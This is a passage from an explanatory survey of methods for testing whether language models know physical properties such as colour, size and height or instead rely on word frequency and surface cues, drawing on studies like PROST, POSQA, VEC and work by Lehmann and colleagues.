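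OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, learned from LAION's captions and images together. The test used only the part of OpenCLIP that processes text and gave it no pictures. On a list of about fifty words with typical colours, OpenCLIP was right 94% of the time, compared with 55% for the caption counts and 49% for the larger BERT, which learned from text alone. Since the captions are biased too, OpenCLIP's advantage most likely comes from the images. A caption may say only "banana on a plate", but the photograph shows that the banana is yellow.

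A second list of fifteen fruits and vegetables gives weaker support. OpenCLIP scored 80% and the caption counts 71%, a difference of only one or two answers. OpenCLIP's scores on both lists are for the best of ten prompts. Its average over all ten was 77% on the longer list, still well above the caption counts, but 66% on the fruits and vegetables, slightly below the counts.

Images do not make up for everything that captions leave out. Kamath and colleagues studied four things that people rarely put in captions: where objects are relative to each other, what happens before or after the scene, how many objects there are, and what is absent. They estimate that only 0.1% of LAION's captions describe a spatial relation visible in the image. They tested OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion captioned images.

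Scale helped with counting, although reaching human performance that way would take far more computing power than is practical. It made little or no difference to the other three. On questions about whether one object is on, under, or to the left or right of another, the smallest model scored 30.6% and the four larger ones scored between 26.0% and 28.4%, where guessing gives 25%. Some models with unpublished training data did much better on these questions; Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5%. It is unclear whether this came from scale or from data chosen to teach the skill, but Kamath and colleagues found that people include such details in captions when instructed to.

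Kamath and colleagues left colour out of their tests because they expected it to be an exception. Colour words are common in captions and mean much the same thing with every object. Black shoes and a black horse, for example, are roughly the same colour. A model can therefore learn what "yellow" looks like from taxis and lemons, and recognise it in photographs of bananas even if the captions for bananas never mention it. By contrast, learning to recognise "before a game" is little help with "before an exam", because the two scenes look nothing alike. This explanation fits the results for colour, but they did not test it. It also cannot explain PaLM's success, because PaLM had no photographs to learn from.

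Words for size and weight depend more on the kind of object described than colour words do. A large mouse is much smaller than a small elephant, so a model that has learned which objects people call "large" still has to learn how their sizes compare.

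## Comparing sizes and heights when frequency is held constant

Colour gave researchers a ready-made conflict between text and fact, because people write "green banana" so often. Size is harder to test this way because the more common of two names may belong to either the larger or the smaller thing. Researchers therefore have to separate frequency from knowledge by the way they choose, arrange and score the questions. They use several controls, each of which rules out a different false explanation for a correct answer.

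### Swapping the two objects

The simplest control is to ask every question twice, once with the objects in each order. A model that always names the first object, or always fills a blank with "larger", gets one of the two versions right and scores 50%.

Accuracy can be much lower when a model has to compare each pair correctly in both orders. Talmor and colleagues published a grid of answers from the largest RoBERTa model, which compared eight objects of increasing size (a nail, a pen, a laptop, a table, a house, an airplane, a city and the sun) with one another by choosing "larger" or "smaller". Each of the 28 pairs appears in both orders, making 56 sentences. RoBERTa got 47 right, or 84%, the same as its score on the whole test. Its nine errors fall on nine different pairs, so it contradicted itself on each of these. For example, it made an airplane larger than a house and a house larger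 than an airplane. If a pair counts as correct only when both orders are right, accuracy falls to 19 out of 28, or 68%. Choosing words at random would give 25% on this measure.

In eight of the nine contradictions, the model chose "larger" both times. Four of these involve the sun, and Talmor and colleagues noticed that the model mostly chose "larger" for such pairs regardless of the rest of the sentence.

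RoBERTa's answers in the grid show no clear bias toward calling the object with the more common name larger. A model with that bias would get some pairs wrong in both orders, and RoBERTa got none wrong in both. "House" is presumably a more common word than "airplane", yet the model did not consistently rate the house as larger. Eight objects are too few to be conclusive, though, and Talmor and colleagues did not count how often the names occur.

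### Asking for the smaller object

If a model always names the same object, such as the house in every pair that includes one, swapping the order of the objects does not change its answers. Reversing the question exposes this preference, because the model gets one version right and the other wrong, averaging 50%.

The height questions in PROST use four objects at a time from a list of six: a book, a microwave, a table, a car, a house and a mountain. In one template, balls drop from the heights of the four objects, and the model has to say which ball takes the longest, or the shortest, time to fall. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked both versions for every choice of four objects in every order, which gives 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 720 questions for each template. A model that always named the tallest object would get every "longest" question right and every "shortest" question wrong, so it would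 average 50%. Guessing would also average 50% if there were two options, but with four it averages 25%.

The best score on height, 55.2%, seems to partly reflect a general preference for tall objects. It came from a three-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA, which is T5 with further training on question answering. The model's accuracy on a question and on the reversed question differed by 46.2 points. If the two height templates behaved alike, it was right about 78% of the time in one direction and 32% in the other. One of the ALBERT models scored lower, at 42.0%, but with a difference of only 0.7 points, so a preference for tall objects probably doesn't explain its score. But the ALBERT models were sensitive to the correct object's position in the scene. Over all the questions about objects, they averaged 44.2% when it came last and 9.7% when it came third.

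Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues thought that larger models and more text were unlikely to solve these problems. That prediction has not held up well for reversed questions. Lehmann and colleagues asked ten newer models for both the higher and the lower of two values. Most were less accurate when asked for the lower one, but the difference shrank as the models got larger and was negligible in Qwen3-32B.

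### Baselines that ignore size

Neither control can detect a model that has linked common names with large things, because such a model answers consistently in both orders and both directions. Researchers need a baseline to find out whether this link could explain a score.

Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) used a related check in an early study, *How Pre-trained Word Representations Capture Commonsense Physical Comparisons*. They gave a small neural network the embeddings of two words, such as "bed" and "hand". They trained it on about 100 comparisons for each of five properties, including size and weight, and tested it on about 1,000 more. The test was therefore not zero-shot. They ran each pair through the network in both orders and combined the results, so word order could not affect the answer.

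Almost every object in the test had also appeared in training, so the network could have learned that "house" is usually the larger object in a pair without comparing anything. Goel and colleagues measured this with a majority-label baseline, which looks up whether each word was mostly the larger or the smaller one in training and answers accordingly. Averaged over the five properties, the baseline scored 64%, and the networks scored between 75% and 78%, depending on the type of embedding. A version of the network that received only one of the two words scored 66% to 67%, so only about 10 points of the full network's score on this dataset required a comparison.

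The network did better on a separate set of 486 size comparisons, although only about a third of the words had appeared in training. It scored 88% to 91%, while versions that received only one word scored 65% to 74%. This is good evidence that embeddings contain information that helps rank objects by size.

It is less clear what that information is. Goel and colleagues found that the networks had learned a consistent order of all the objects, and that this order could account for their answers. For the simplest networks, the design guarantees such an order. A linear network that receives the difference between two embeddings, e₁ − e₂, and multiplies it by a list of weights w computes

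w · (e₁ − e₂) = w · e₁ − w · e₂,

so each word gets a single score, and the word with the higher score counts as the larger object. The score might represent size, but embeddings can also reflect how common a word is, and a ranking by frequency would be just as consistent. Neither of the baselines uses counts from a corpus, so they leave this possibility open.

A baseline that uses only word counts would address this. Lehmann and colleagues did something similar for well-known things, using page views instead of word counts. The table shows how often the more popular item in a pair has the higher value. It also shows how often the correct item is closer than the other to words like "largest" in word embeddings.

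| Items and property | Number of items | Popularity is right | Association is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, population | 196 | 68% | 68% |
| Stadiums, capacity | 999 | 65% | 51% |
| Cities, population | 1,000 | 63% | 61% |
| Rivers, length | 999 | 61% | 54% |
| Universities, students | 1,000 | 61% | 55% |
| Chilli peppers, hotness | 45 | 61% | 58% |
| People, social media followers | 999 | 58% | 52% |
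| Mountains, elevation | 997 | 56% | 52% |
| Buildings, height | 1,000 | 50% | 55% |
| Chemical elements, atomic number | 118 | 24% | 50% |

Popularity predicts size less well than the example of Mount Everest suggests. Among the thousand or so most popular mountains, the more popular of two is the higher one only 56% of the time, and for buildings popularity does not predict size at all. Among the chemical elements, the less popular of two is the heavier one 76% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the best known.

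A score of 60% would therefore be worse than the page-view rule on country populations, but ten points better on building heights.

### Matching and splitting

Researchers can also prevent frequency from helping by comparing only objects whose names are about equally common. However, this excludes every comparison between a famous mountain and an obscure one, and the remaining pairs may not be typical. Matching also depends on accurate counts. Two rivers with equal page views are not matched if one name occurs ten times as often in the training text.

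The alternative is to keep the unequal pairs and report accuracy separately for agreeing and conflicting pairs. The calculation with k and f starts from these two accuracies, and the difference between them indicates how strongly a model favours frequent names.

The difference can still be misleading if frequency is correlated with another cue. Suppose a model ignores popularity and always picks the river whose name is more closely associated with "longest". If this gives the right answer for 80% of the agreeing pairs but only 40% of the conflicting ones, the model will appear to strongly favor popular rivers. Lehmann and colleagues designed their study to avoid this problem.

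### Sixteen kinds of question

The study took its facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and used up to 1,000 of the most popular items for each of the ten properties in the table. The items were sorted by value and divided into a higher and a lower half, and each item was paired with one random partner from each half, so some pairs are very close in value and others far apart. The ten models came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every question in the six wordings and two orders described earlier.

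Lehmann and colleagues also asked the models for the values themselves, such as the length of the Danube in kilometres. They asked for each value in three ways and kept the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. They could then check whether these answers put the two items in the right order.

For each question, they recorded whether four things favoured the item with the higher value:

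- **Popularity:** it has more page views.
- **Order:** the question names it first.
- **Co-occurrence:** its embedding is closer to words like "longest" than the other item's is.
- **Own numbers:** the values the model stated put it ahead.

Four yes-or-no features give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. For example, the question "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" names the longer river, the Nile, second. If the Nile also has more page views, a stronger association with "longest" and a greater length according to the model, the question belongs to the combination yes, no, yes, yes, where "no" means that the longer river is not named first.

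Some combinations are much rarer than others, so for each model, property and wording, Lehmann and colleagues counted the questions in the rarest combination and randomly selected that many from each of the other 15. In the resulting subset, each feature favours the correct answer exactly half the time, whatever the values of the other three. Questions where popularity favours the correct answer therefore have the same mix of orders, associations and correct or incorrect numbers as questions where it doesn't. If a model is more accurate on the first group, none of those three features can be the reason.

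Balancing the features this way discards most of the data. For Qwen3-32B, it kept 3,872 of 18,322 answers about rivers. For OLMo2-32B, it kept only 96 of 4,704 answers about countries, one for each combination in each wording, so results for individual properties can be very uncertain. The subset is also deliberately unrepresentative, since the model's own numbers give the wrong order half the time, so accuracy on it does not show how often the model answers ordinary questions correctly.

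### The risk ratio

Lehmann and colleagues measured each feature's effect with the risk ratio, a statistic from medical research:

RR = P(correct | the feature favours the right answer) / P(correct | the feature favours the wrong answer)

A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. For order, they reported the larger of the ratio and its inverse, because some models are biased toward the first item and others toward the second.

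Popularity had a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.25, and co-occurrence about 1.05 to 1.15. Both effects appeared in models of every size. The order of the items had the largest effect of the three surface cues in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. The ratio for the model's own numbers rose with model size, to about 1.5 in the largest models. In most small and medium-sized models, order mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right.

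The two groups of questions are the same size, so a model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each. If a model is right 70% of the time overall, a popularity ratio of 1.1 means it scores 73% when the more popular item is correct and 67% when it isn't. A ratio of 1.25 means 78% and 62%. Popularity therefore has a real effect, but it is far too small for the models to have relied on popularity alone. At the same overall accuracy, a ratio of 1.5 for the model's own numbers would mean 84% and 56%. By contrast, a small model with an overall accuracy of 54% and a ratio of 2 for order would score 72% when the correct item is in its preferred position and 36% when it is in the other.

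Risk ratios are suitable for comparing features within one model but not for comparing models. A feature that raises accuracy by 15 points has a ratio of 1.5 if accuracy without it is 30%, but 1.25 if that accuracy is 60%. If a small and a large model have the same ratio for popularity, the number of points by which their accuracy is higher on popular items can still differ.

### Predicting a model's choices

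The risk ratios measure one cue at a time. To measure how much of a model's behaviour the surface cues explain together, Lehmann and colleagues used the logistic regression described earlier, which predicts a model's choice from popularity, association and position. They fitted it separately for each model, property and wording, and tested it on new pairs.

The regression predicted the smallest models' choices better than their own numbers did, but this is weak evidence that small models answer from surface cues, because the accuracies are low. For the two smallest models, Llama3-1B and OLMo2-1B, the regression predicted 59% and 60% of choices, where guessing would give about 50%, and the models' own numbers predicted even fewer. Many of these models' choices look close to random, and Lehmann and colleagues found that the two were barely more accurate than chance.

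The problem with larger models is different, because a high score for the regression is weak evidence of a shortcut when the model is usually right. The regression predicted 65% of the choices of both OLMo2-32B and Qwen3-32B, more than for the smallest models. But it apparently covered all the pairs, not just the balanced subset, and in the full set popularity is often a good guide to the right answer. Its best results for these two models, 75%, were on chemical elements. The less popular element has the higher atomic number in 76% of those pairs, so the regression would predict about 76% of the choices of a model that knew every atomic number.

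Swapping the order of the items in a question can help separate the explanations, because it changes nothing else. Lehmann and colleagues did this for the questions on which the regression and the model's own numbers had both predicted the model's choice. In nearly every model, about 30% of these choices stayed the same even though the regression now predicted the opposite, which suggests that the model had relied on its numbers. Many choices by the small and medium-sized models changed with the order. For the larger models, roughly half of the choices remained ambiguous because both methods still predicted the same answer.

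Larger models also seemed to rely more on their numbers when those numbers were further apart, and so more likely to give the right order. If a model's figures for two rivers are 300 and 3,000 kilometres, even large errors are unlikely to change which is longer. Lehmann and colleagues examined cases where the numbers and the surface cues favoured different answers. In the largest models, the gap between the two figures was on average about 0.79 standard deviations bigger when the choice matched the numbers than when it matched the cues. In the smallest models, the difference was about 0.04. This correlation does not show that the models assessed how reliable their figures were.

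### When a choice contradicts the model's own numbers

A model whose choice contradicts its own numbers may be using a shortcut, but there are other explanations. A model can learn that one river is longer than another without learning either length, for example because people call one a great river and the other a stream. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) reports a clear case of this outside physical knowledge. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were asked about political parties in Japan and South Korea. When asked which party's manifesto emphasized an issue most, they were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for always giving the best single answer. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale of emphasis, they were right only 22.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% for always giving the best single answer.

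Attia and Chudziak suggest that writers compare parties more often than they measure them. By contrast, reference works state the lengths of rivers and heights of mountains as numbers. Lehmann and colleagues also found the opposite pattern, with models' numerical answers giving more accurate rankings than their direct choices. However, the study's figures may somewhat exaggerate the accuracy of the numbers. When an answer contained several numbers, the program kept the one closest to the true value. The study also excluded questions where the model gave no usable answer, which for Llama3-8B averaged 11.4% of questions and reached 47.6% for one property. If Llama3-8B tended to give no number when it was uncertain, that would help explain why its numbers looked more accurate than those of much larger models.

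The error may also occur in the comparison itself. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) stated both values in each question, such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, so the models did not have to recall either value. The seven models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close.

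The researchers then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one length over the other. When the lengths differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the actual difference explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. With 110 cm and 1.2 m, the cues conflict, since 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit. A model could therefore recall two heights correctly in different units, such as feet and metres, and still choose the wrong mountain for reasons unrelated to how common the mountains' names are.

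### The effect of written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning first can state both values before comparing them. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with the three Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, as noted earlier, and their choices agreed with their separately stated numbers more often by almost the same amount.

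Reasoning also changed the risk ratios. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, the effects of popularity, order and co-occurrence all fell to negligible levels. In the smallest model, popularity and co-occurrence mattered about as much as before, and the effect of order was weaker but still strong. This is the study's best evidence that the larger models' preference for popular names comes from answering without reasoning, and that reasoning can correct it.

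The models still did not always follow their stated numbers, sometimes because the reasoning produced different ones. When Lehmann and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for two heights directly, it gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier, which reverses the order of the actual heights, 979 and 1,534 metres. When it reasoned about which mountain is lower, it recalled heights of about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis. The researchers count this choice as inconsistent with the heights the model gave directly, although it agrees with those in the reasoning. Some of the reasoning also ran past the 1,024-token limit without reaching an answer.

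### Page views and hidden cues

Lehmann and colleagues balanced page views, not word counts, so their results hold frequency constant only as far as page views track word counts. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products occur in the 7.4 trillion tokens of training text of two OLMo models. The average rank correlation between these counts and Wikipedia page views was 0.76.

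That figure is inflated because half of the names were among the rarest in the sample and half among the most common, and almost any measure of popularity would separate these two groups. The average correlation was 0.41 within the common half and 0.10 within the rare half. Lehmann and colleagues chose popular items, so the common half is more relevant. In that half, the correlation for places was 0.70, which makes page views a reasonable substitute for counts of rivers, mountains and cities. For organisations it was 0.28, so page views may be a poor guide to how often the names of universities appear. Measuring frequency inaccurately usually makes its effect look smaller, so the true effect may be larger than the ratios of 1.1 to 1.25 suggest.

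Chan and colleagues avoided this problem by counting names in the models' own training text, combining all the variants of each name. They found that, for country areas, the largest OLMo-2 model came to follow the true values more than it followed frequency. This fits with the small popularity effect that Lehmann and colleagues found in the finished version of that model. Chan and colleagues' comparisons covered countries, US states, universities, films and people, but not rivers, mountains or buildings.

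Balancing also does nothing about cues that nobody measured. A model might guess that a river in Siberia is long because many rivers there are, for instance. This would be neither a preference for common names nor knowledge of that particular river. Lehmann and colleagues estimated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain each result, using a formula called the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

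The risk ratio of 1.15 for popularity has an E-value of about 1.57, meaning a hidden factor could fully explain the effect only if it were associated with both popularity and correct answers by risk ratios of at least 1.57 each. A factor that strong is quite possible. The effect of order in Qwen3-1.7B has an E-value of 3.28, and a hidden cause is very unlikely because every pair appears in both orders.

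### Stronger models

The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, and all ten are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence on stronger models comes from Abdallah and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. When the wrong options were three answers more popular than the correct one, instead of randomly chosen answers, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 6.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 7.4. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, fell by 5.6 points, from 70.1% to 64.5%.

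More popular options might also be more plausible, which would make the questions harder for a different reason. Abdallah and colleagues found only a weak correlation between popularity and plausibility, below 0.24. Their results suggest that reasoning does not always remove the effect of popularity, even though it nearly did in the larger Qwen3 models. But their questions require combining several facts and are not about size, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

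Stronger models are also less likely to contradict themselves. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) measured how often models' comparisons conflict with one another. When the models compared the east-west positions of US cities, the inconsistency score was 0% for GPT-4o and 82.2% for Llama-3-8B. Many models had trouble with negative longitudes, which probably explains some of the gap. On time comparisons, GPT-4o scored between 1.1% and 13.7%, and Llama-3-8B between 23.9% and 27.0%. Low scores like GPT-4o's make a strong preference for one answer position unlikely. They are not evidence against reliance on frequency, because a model that always ranked the more famous of two mountains as higher would never contradict itself.

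Nobody appears to have published a balanced test of physical sizes on the leading models of 2026. Most of the method would work unchanged, since it uses a model's answers, public facts and page views. Lehmann and colleagues also used probabilities to choose among a model's three stated values. Companies often do not disclose these probabilities, but researchers could take the median value instead.

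## Changing the context, the words, the training text or the senses

Balancing a test removes only the cues that researchers have measured. They can avoid this limit by changing the situation a question describes, the names of the objects, the text a model learns from, or whether it also learns from pictures.

### Contexts that reverse the usual sizes

*Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context* (Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2023) tests whether models can identify the bigger of two objects in a context that may reverse their usual sizes. A house is normally bigger than a light bulb, for example, but not if the house is inside the bulb. The test uses 1,112 sentences, made by inserting everyday nouns into 139 templates. The templates are built around verb phrases that imply something about size, such as "contains" and "fills". Some of the sentences are ordinary, as when a man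 finds a key in a key box, and others reverse the usual sizes, as when he finds a monitor in a key box.

In the reversed sentences, a model gets the wrong answer if it relies on what it has learned about the usual sizes of monitors and key boxes, whether it learned facts or word counts. A model that consistently scores high on these sentences must therefore be using the information in them.

GPT-3, in a version called text-davinci-003, was right on 85.6% of the ordinary sentences and 41.5% of the reversed ones. Crowd workers scored 81.4% and 79.8%. The earlier calculation with k and f can be adapted to estimate how often the sentence determined the answer. Suppose a model answers from the sentence in a share c of cases, and otherwise gives the usual order of sizes, which it gets right with probability s. Its scores are then

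O = c + (1 − c)s on ordinary sentences, and
R = c + (1 − c)(1 − s) on reversed ones,

so c = O + R − 1. The table applies this to four of the models and to people. It also gives their scores on the same kind of question with no context.

| | Ordinary | Reversed | No context | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 72.0% | 34.6% | 70.1% | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 69.2% | 41.3% | 63.9% | 0.11 | 0.66 |
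| T0++ | 68.2% | 53.0% | 58.9% | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3 | 85.6% | 41.5% | 76.4% | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| People | 81.4% | 79.8% | 79.1% | 0.61 | 0.52 |

For all four models, s is close to the score without context, which suggests that the calculation is roughly right. By this estimate, the sentence determined only about a quarter of GPT-3's answers. T0++, a smaller model trained to follow instructions, did better than GPT-3 on the reversed sentences, apparently because it had learned less about the usual sizes and so was misled less often, not because it interpreted the sentences better. For people, s is about one half, so when they did not answer from the sentence, they seem to have guessed instead of giving the usual order. Some of the sentences are also ambiguous. If a handkerchief covers a desk, the handkerchief may be huge or may cover only part of the desk.

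GPT-3 relied heavily on prepositions. On sentences with "in" or "into", it scored 94.0% when they were ordinary and 56.7% when they were reversed, so c was about 0.51. On sentences without either word, such as "A refrigerator fills a bin", it scored 78.8% and 29.6%, so c was 0.08. For people, c was 0.66 with the prepositions and 0.57 without them.

A model could pass the easier half of this test just by assuming that whatever follows "in" is bigger. The test also doesn't show why a model fails. GPT-3 may have answered that the house is bigger because it had learned how big houses are, or because "house" is a much more common word than "bulb". Separating these explanations would require reversing both agreeing and conflicting pairs and comparing the results. Kondo and colleagues did not divide their pairs this way, and their models are several years old, so the size of the effect in current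 models is an open question.

### Swapping the stated sizes

A prompt can also state the sizes outright. In *POSQA*, Shu, Han and colleagues (2023) did this with 92 things, from a proton to the universe. Half of their 12,000 questions are yes/no questions such as "Is Mars bigger than an atom?", and the other half ask which of two things is bigger or smaller. They asked the questions with no sizes stated, with the true size of each thing, and with the two sizes swapped.

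GPT-3.5's accuracy on yes/no questions was 69% when the prompt gave no sizes, 90% when it gave the true sizes and 38% when it gave swapped sizes. The table shows the results for the "which" questions. Flan-T5 is a family of Google models trained to follow instructions.

| Model | No sizes | True sizes | Swapped sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small (80 million parameters) | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| Flan-T5 Large (780 million) | 63% | 77% | 32% |
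| Flan-T5 XL (3 billion) | 72% | 88% | 18% |
| GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion) | 69% | 89% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 90% | 29% |

The answer key uses the real sizes, so a model that follows the swapped sizes is marked wrong. Shu and colleagues conclude that language models rely more on what the prompt states than on what they have stored, and worry that false statements could easily mislead the models.

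The drop shows that the prompt affected the models' answers, but it doesn't show whether the models had stored knowledge of the sizes. Suppose an exam question states that a proton is thousands of kilometres wide and that Mars is smaller than an atom, then asks which is bigger. A student who knows astronomy may take the figures as a premise and answer "the proton", which is also the answer a student who has never heard of protons or Mars will give. Both score zero. The prompts given to the models likewise included no instruction on whether to trust the figures.

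A high score with swapped sizes is no more informative. The smallest Flan-T5 had the best score in that column, 52%, but it scored the same with true sizes because it didn't use the figures. The difference between the last two columns is a better measure of how much a model uses them. If a model follows false figures as readily as true ones, this difference estimates how often the figures determined its answer, which is 61% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 70% for Flan-T5 XL. That assumption may be wrong, since a model with some knowledge of sizes could follow figures more often when they agree with that knowledge.

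Only the questions without sizes test stored knowledge. A model might get 73% on these by favouring the more common names, and the study has no baseline that uses only word counts to rule this out. On a sample of 100 questions, people who looked nothing up were right 88% of the time and ChatGPT was right 77% of the time.

Another version of the prompt gives the true size of only one of the two things, so the model must recall the other. This tests reading and memory together. On yes/no questions, GPT-3.5 stayed at 69% when given the first thing's size and rose to 75% when given the second's. It evidently made much less use of one size than of two, either because its own estimate of the missing size was poor or because it failed to compare the two sizes.

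Shu and colleagues also replaced both sizes with a blank marker, so the added sentences contained no figures. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 69% to 80% on yes/no questions and fell from 73% to 64% on "which" questions. Since uninformative sentences can change a score by about ten points in either direction, only much larger effects, like those of swapping the sizes, are safe to interpret.

### Invented names

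A newly invented word has no frequency in the training text and has never occurred near "heavy" or "light". A test could describe a "trelk" as a solid steel cube and a "vompin" as a foam cube of the same size, then ask which is heavier. Asking again with the names exchanged would cancel any preference for one name. Researchers should also search an open corpus for each name to check that it is new. "Wug", for example, which Yu and colleagues used in their grammar experiment, comes from a famous 1950s psychology test and occurs in many papers.

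This control removes the effect of how often the names appear in training text, but not the effect of how often the words in the descriptions appear. People often write "heavy steel", so a model could choose the trelk just because its description contains "steel". The description could avoid such words by saying that the trelk bent the shelf and the vompin blew off it. A model then has to infer weight from what happened, which is closer to the knowledge the test is meant to measure. However, stories about bent shelves may also mention heavy things.

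A test could remove every familiar clue by stating only that a trelk outweighs a vompin and a vompin outweighs a sarn. Answering whether a trelk outweighs a sarn then requires no physical knowledge, because the same reasoning works for age or price. Invented names therefore involve a trade-off, since the descriptions that leave the least room for word associations also require the least knowledge of physics.

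Invented names can also have associations. A model splits an unfamiliar word into pieces, and a name like "trelkstone" contains a piece, "stone", that often appears near "heavy" in training text. Short names assigned at random to the descriptions reduce this problem.

In a related control in POSQA, the prompt lists the two true sizes but hides which thing each belongs to. The model has to assume that the sizes come in the same order as the names in the question. Compared with prompts that showed the names, GPT-3.5's score fell by eight points to 82% on "which" questions and by 20 points to 70% on yes/no questions, so it could often use the unlabelled sizes, but less reliably on yes/no questions. The questions still contained the real names, so this control did not remove the effect of name frequency.

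Even a perfect score with invented names wouldn't show how a model answers questions about real objects. The model might correctly work out that a trelk is heavier than a vompin, yet compare the weights of a toaster and a spoon by how common their names are. Lehmann and colleagues found something similar in models that could state the lengths of two rivers but chose the wrong one when comparing them. Tests with invented names measure whether a model can work out a property from a description, but most tests of physical knowledge concern properties it should already have learned.

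### Changing the training text

The most direct way to find out what word counts do to a model is to change the counts and train the model again. A correlation compares questions about common objects with different questions about rare ones, whereas retraining compares the same question in two models:

effect = accuracy after training on the changed text − accuracy after training on the original text

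The difficulty of the question and people's interest in the object are the same for both versions of the text, so they cannot explain a difference between the models. A model's parameters start at random values, so chance affects the result of training. Ideally, researchers train several models on each version and compare the averages.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* bases its causal claim on an experiment of this kind. For a sample of factual questions, the researchers removed from a web corpus the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. They trained one model on the reduced corpus and another on the full corpus. The model trained on the reduced corpus did much worse on questions that originally had many such documents. Unlike a correlation alone, this is strong evidence that the documents caused the higher accuracy.

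Removing documents and retraining doesn't show whether the original model used them to learn facts or to learn which words go together, because each document supplies both. Suppose someone deletes every page that mentions anvils and weight, and the new model no longer ranks anvils as heavy. This would happen whether the original model had learned facts about anvils or had only learned to associate "anvil" with "heavy".

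Researchers could test for a shortcut by adding sentences that name an object but give no information about its weight, much as the Munich experiment made American cities seem larger by repeating their names. They could add thousands of sentences such as "The catalogue listed an anvil on page nine". If the model then became more likely to call an anvil heavier than other objects, the frequency of its name would be the cause. Adding the same number of sentences about a light object like a sponge would show whether frequency can also push a model towards a wrong answer.

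A second experiment could replace some of the catalogue sentences with accounts of people struggling to lift an anvil, keeping the number of mentions fixed. An improvement would then come from the content, not from how often the anvil is named. For colour, researchers could delete instances of "green banana" until the phrase is no more common than "yellow banana", and see whether the model stops answering "green".

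Training a large model is expensive, so such experiments usually have to use small ones, which may depend more on frequency. In the OLMo-2 family, Chan and colleagues found that true country areas predicted choices better than name counts did only in the two larger models. So if the catalogue sentences affected a small model, that would not prove that the leading models have the same weakness. Complete deletion is also hard, because searches miss synonyms.

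Elazar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimate causal effects without retraining. They list the factors that could influence both the counts and a model's answers, then use existing data to estimate the counts' effect with those factors held constant. They conclude that co-occurrence counts influence models' answers to factual questions. The method takes much less computation than retraining, but its estimate can be wrong if the list is incomplete. If people's interest in an object affects both its count and the number of facts they write about it, an analysis that leaves out interest will attribute part of its effect to the count. Retraining doesn't depend on such a list, because the researchers set the counts themselves.

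### The same captions, with and without pictures

Researchers can also keep the text the same and add another source of information. Li and colleagues did this for VEC. They trained three small models from scratch on the captions of 15 million photographs. One learned to fill in missing words, like BERT, and one to predict the next word, like OPT. The third learned to match each caption with its picture, like CLIP. Each had 63 million parameters and went through the data 32 times.

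| Property | BERT-style, text only | OPT-style, text only | CLIP-style, text and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 50.7% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Temperature | 49.5% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Hardness | 50.9% | 50.0% | 62.2% |
| Size | 50.3% | 50.5% | 62.6% |
| Material | 55.4% | 81.4% | 62.9% |

Guessing gives 50% throughout. All three models were trained on the same captions, so more frequent exposure to words such as "toaster" or "heavy" cannot explain the CLIP-style model's higher score on mass. Captions tend to leave out obvious facts, but photographs may show some of them, such as whether people hold an object in one hand. Text alone worked better for material, perhaps because people often write phrases like "wooden table".

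The comparison does not isolate the effect of the pictures, because the CLIP-style model also had a different training task and Li and colleagues had to score it by a different method.

### A possible reason for scores of exactly 50%

The full-size OPT models, which learned from ordinary text, scored about 50% on mass at every size: 50.00% with 125 million parameters, 50.05% with 1.3 billion, 50.14% with 13 billion and 50.21% with 175 billion. The smallest model got exactly 327 of the 654 items right with every wording. Li and colleagues list ten wordings for these comparisons, and random guessing would give exactly 327 only about 3% of the time with a given wording.

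As suggested earlier, the most likely explanation is that OPT nearly always preferred the same adjective, "heavier" or "lighter", whatever the objects were. This remains a hypothesis, because Li and colleagues published accuracies, not the adjectives that the models preferred. The explanation also requires the first object to be heavier in half of the items. Hugging Face's loading script shows that each mass item in the released data has two objects and a label, "<" or ">", but not how many items have each label. Other evidence suggests that the labels are evenly split. The temperature set has 422 items but only 22 objects, which can form at most 231 different pairs, so many pairs must appear more than once. If each pair appears in both orders, the split is exactly even. RoBERTa-base also scored exactly 50.00% on temperature with no variation between wordings, as did the 7-billion-parameter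 version of Meta's first LLaMA model on height.

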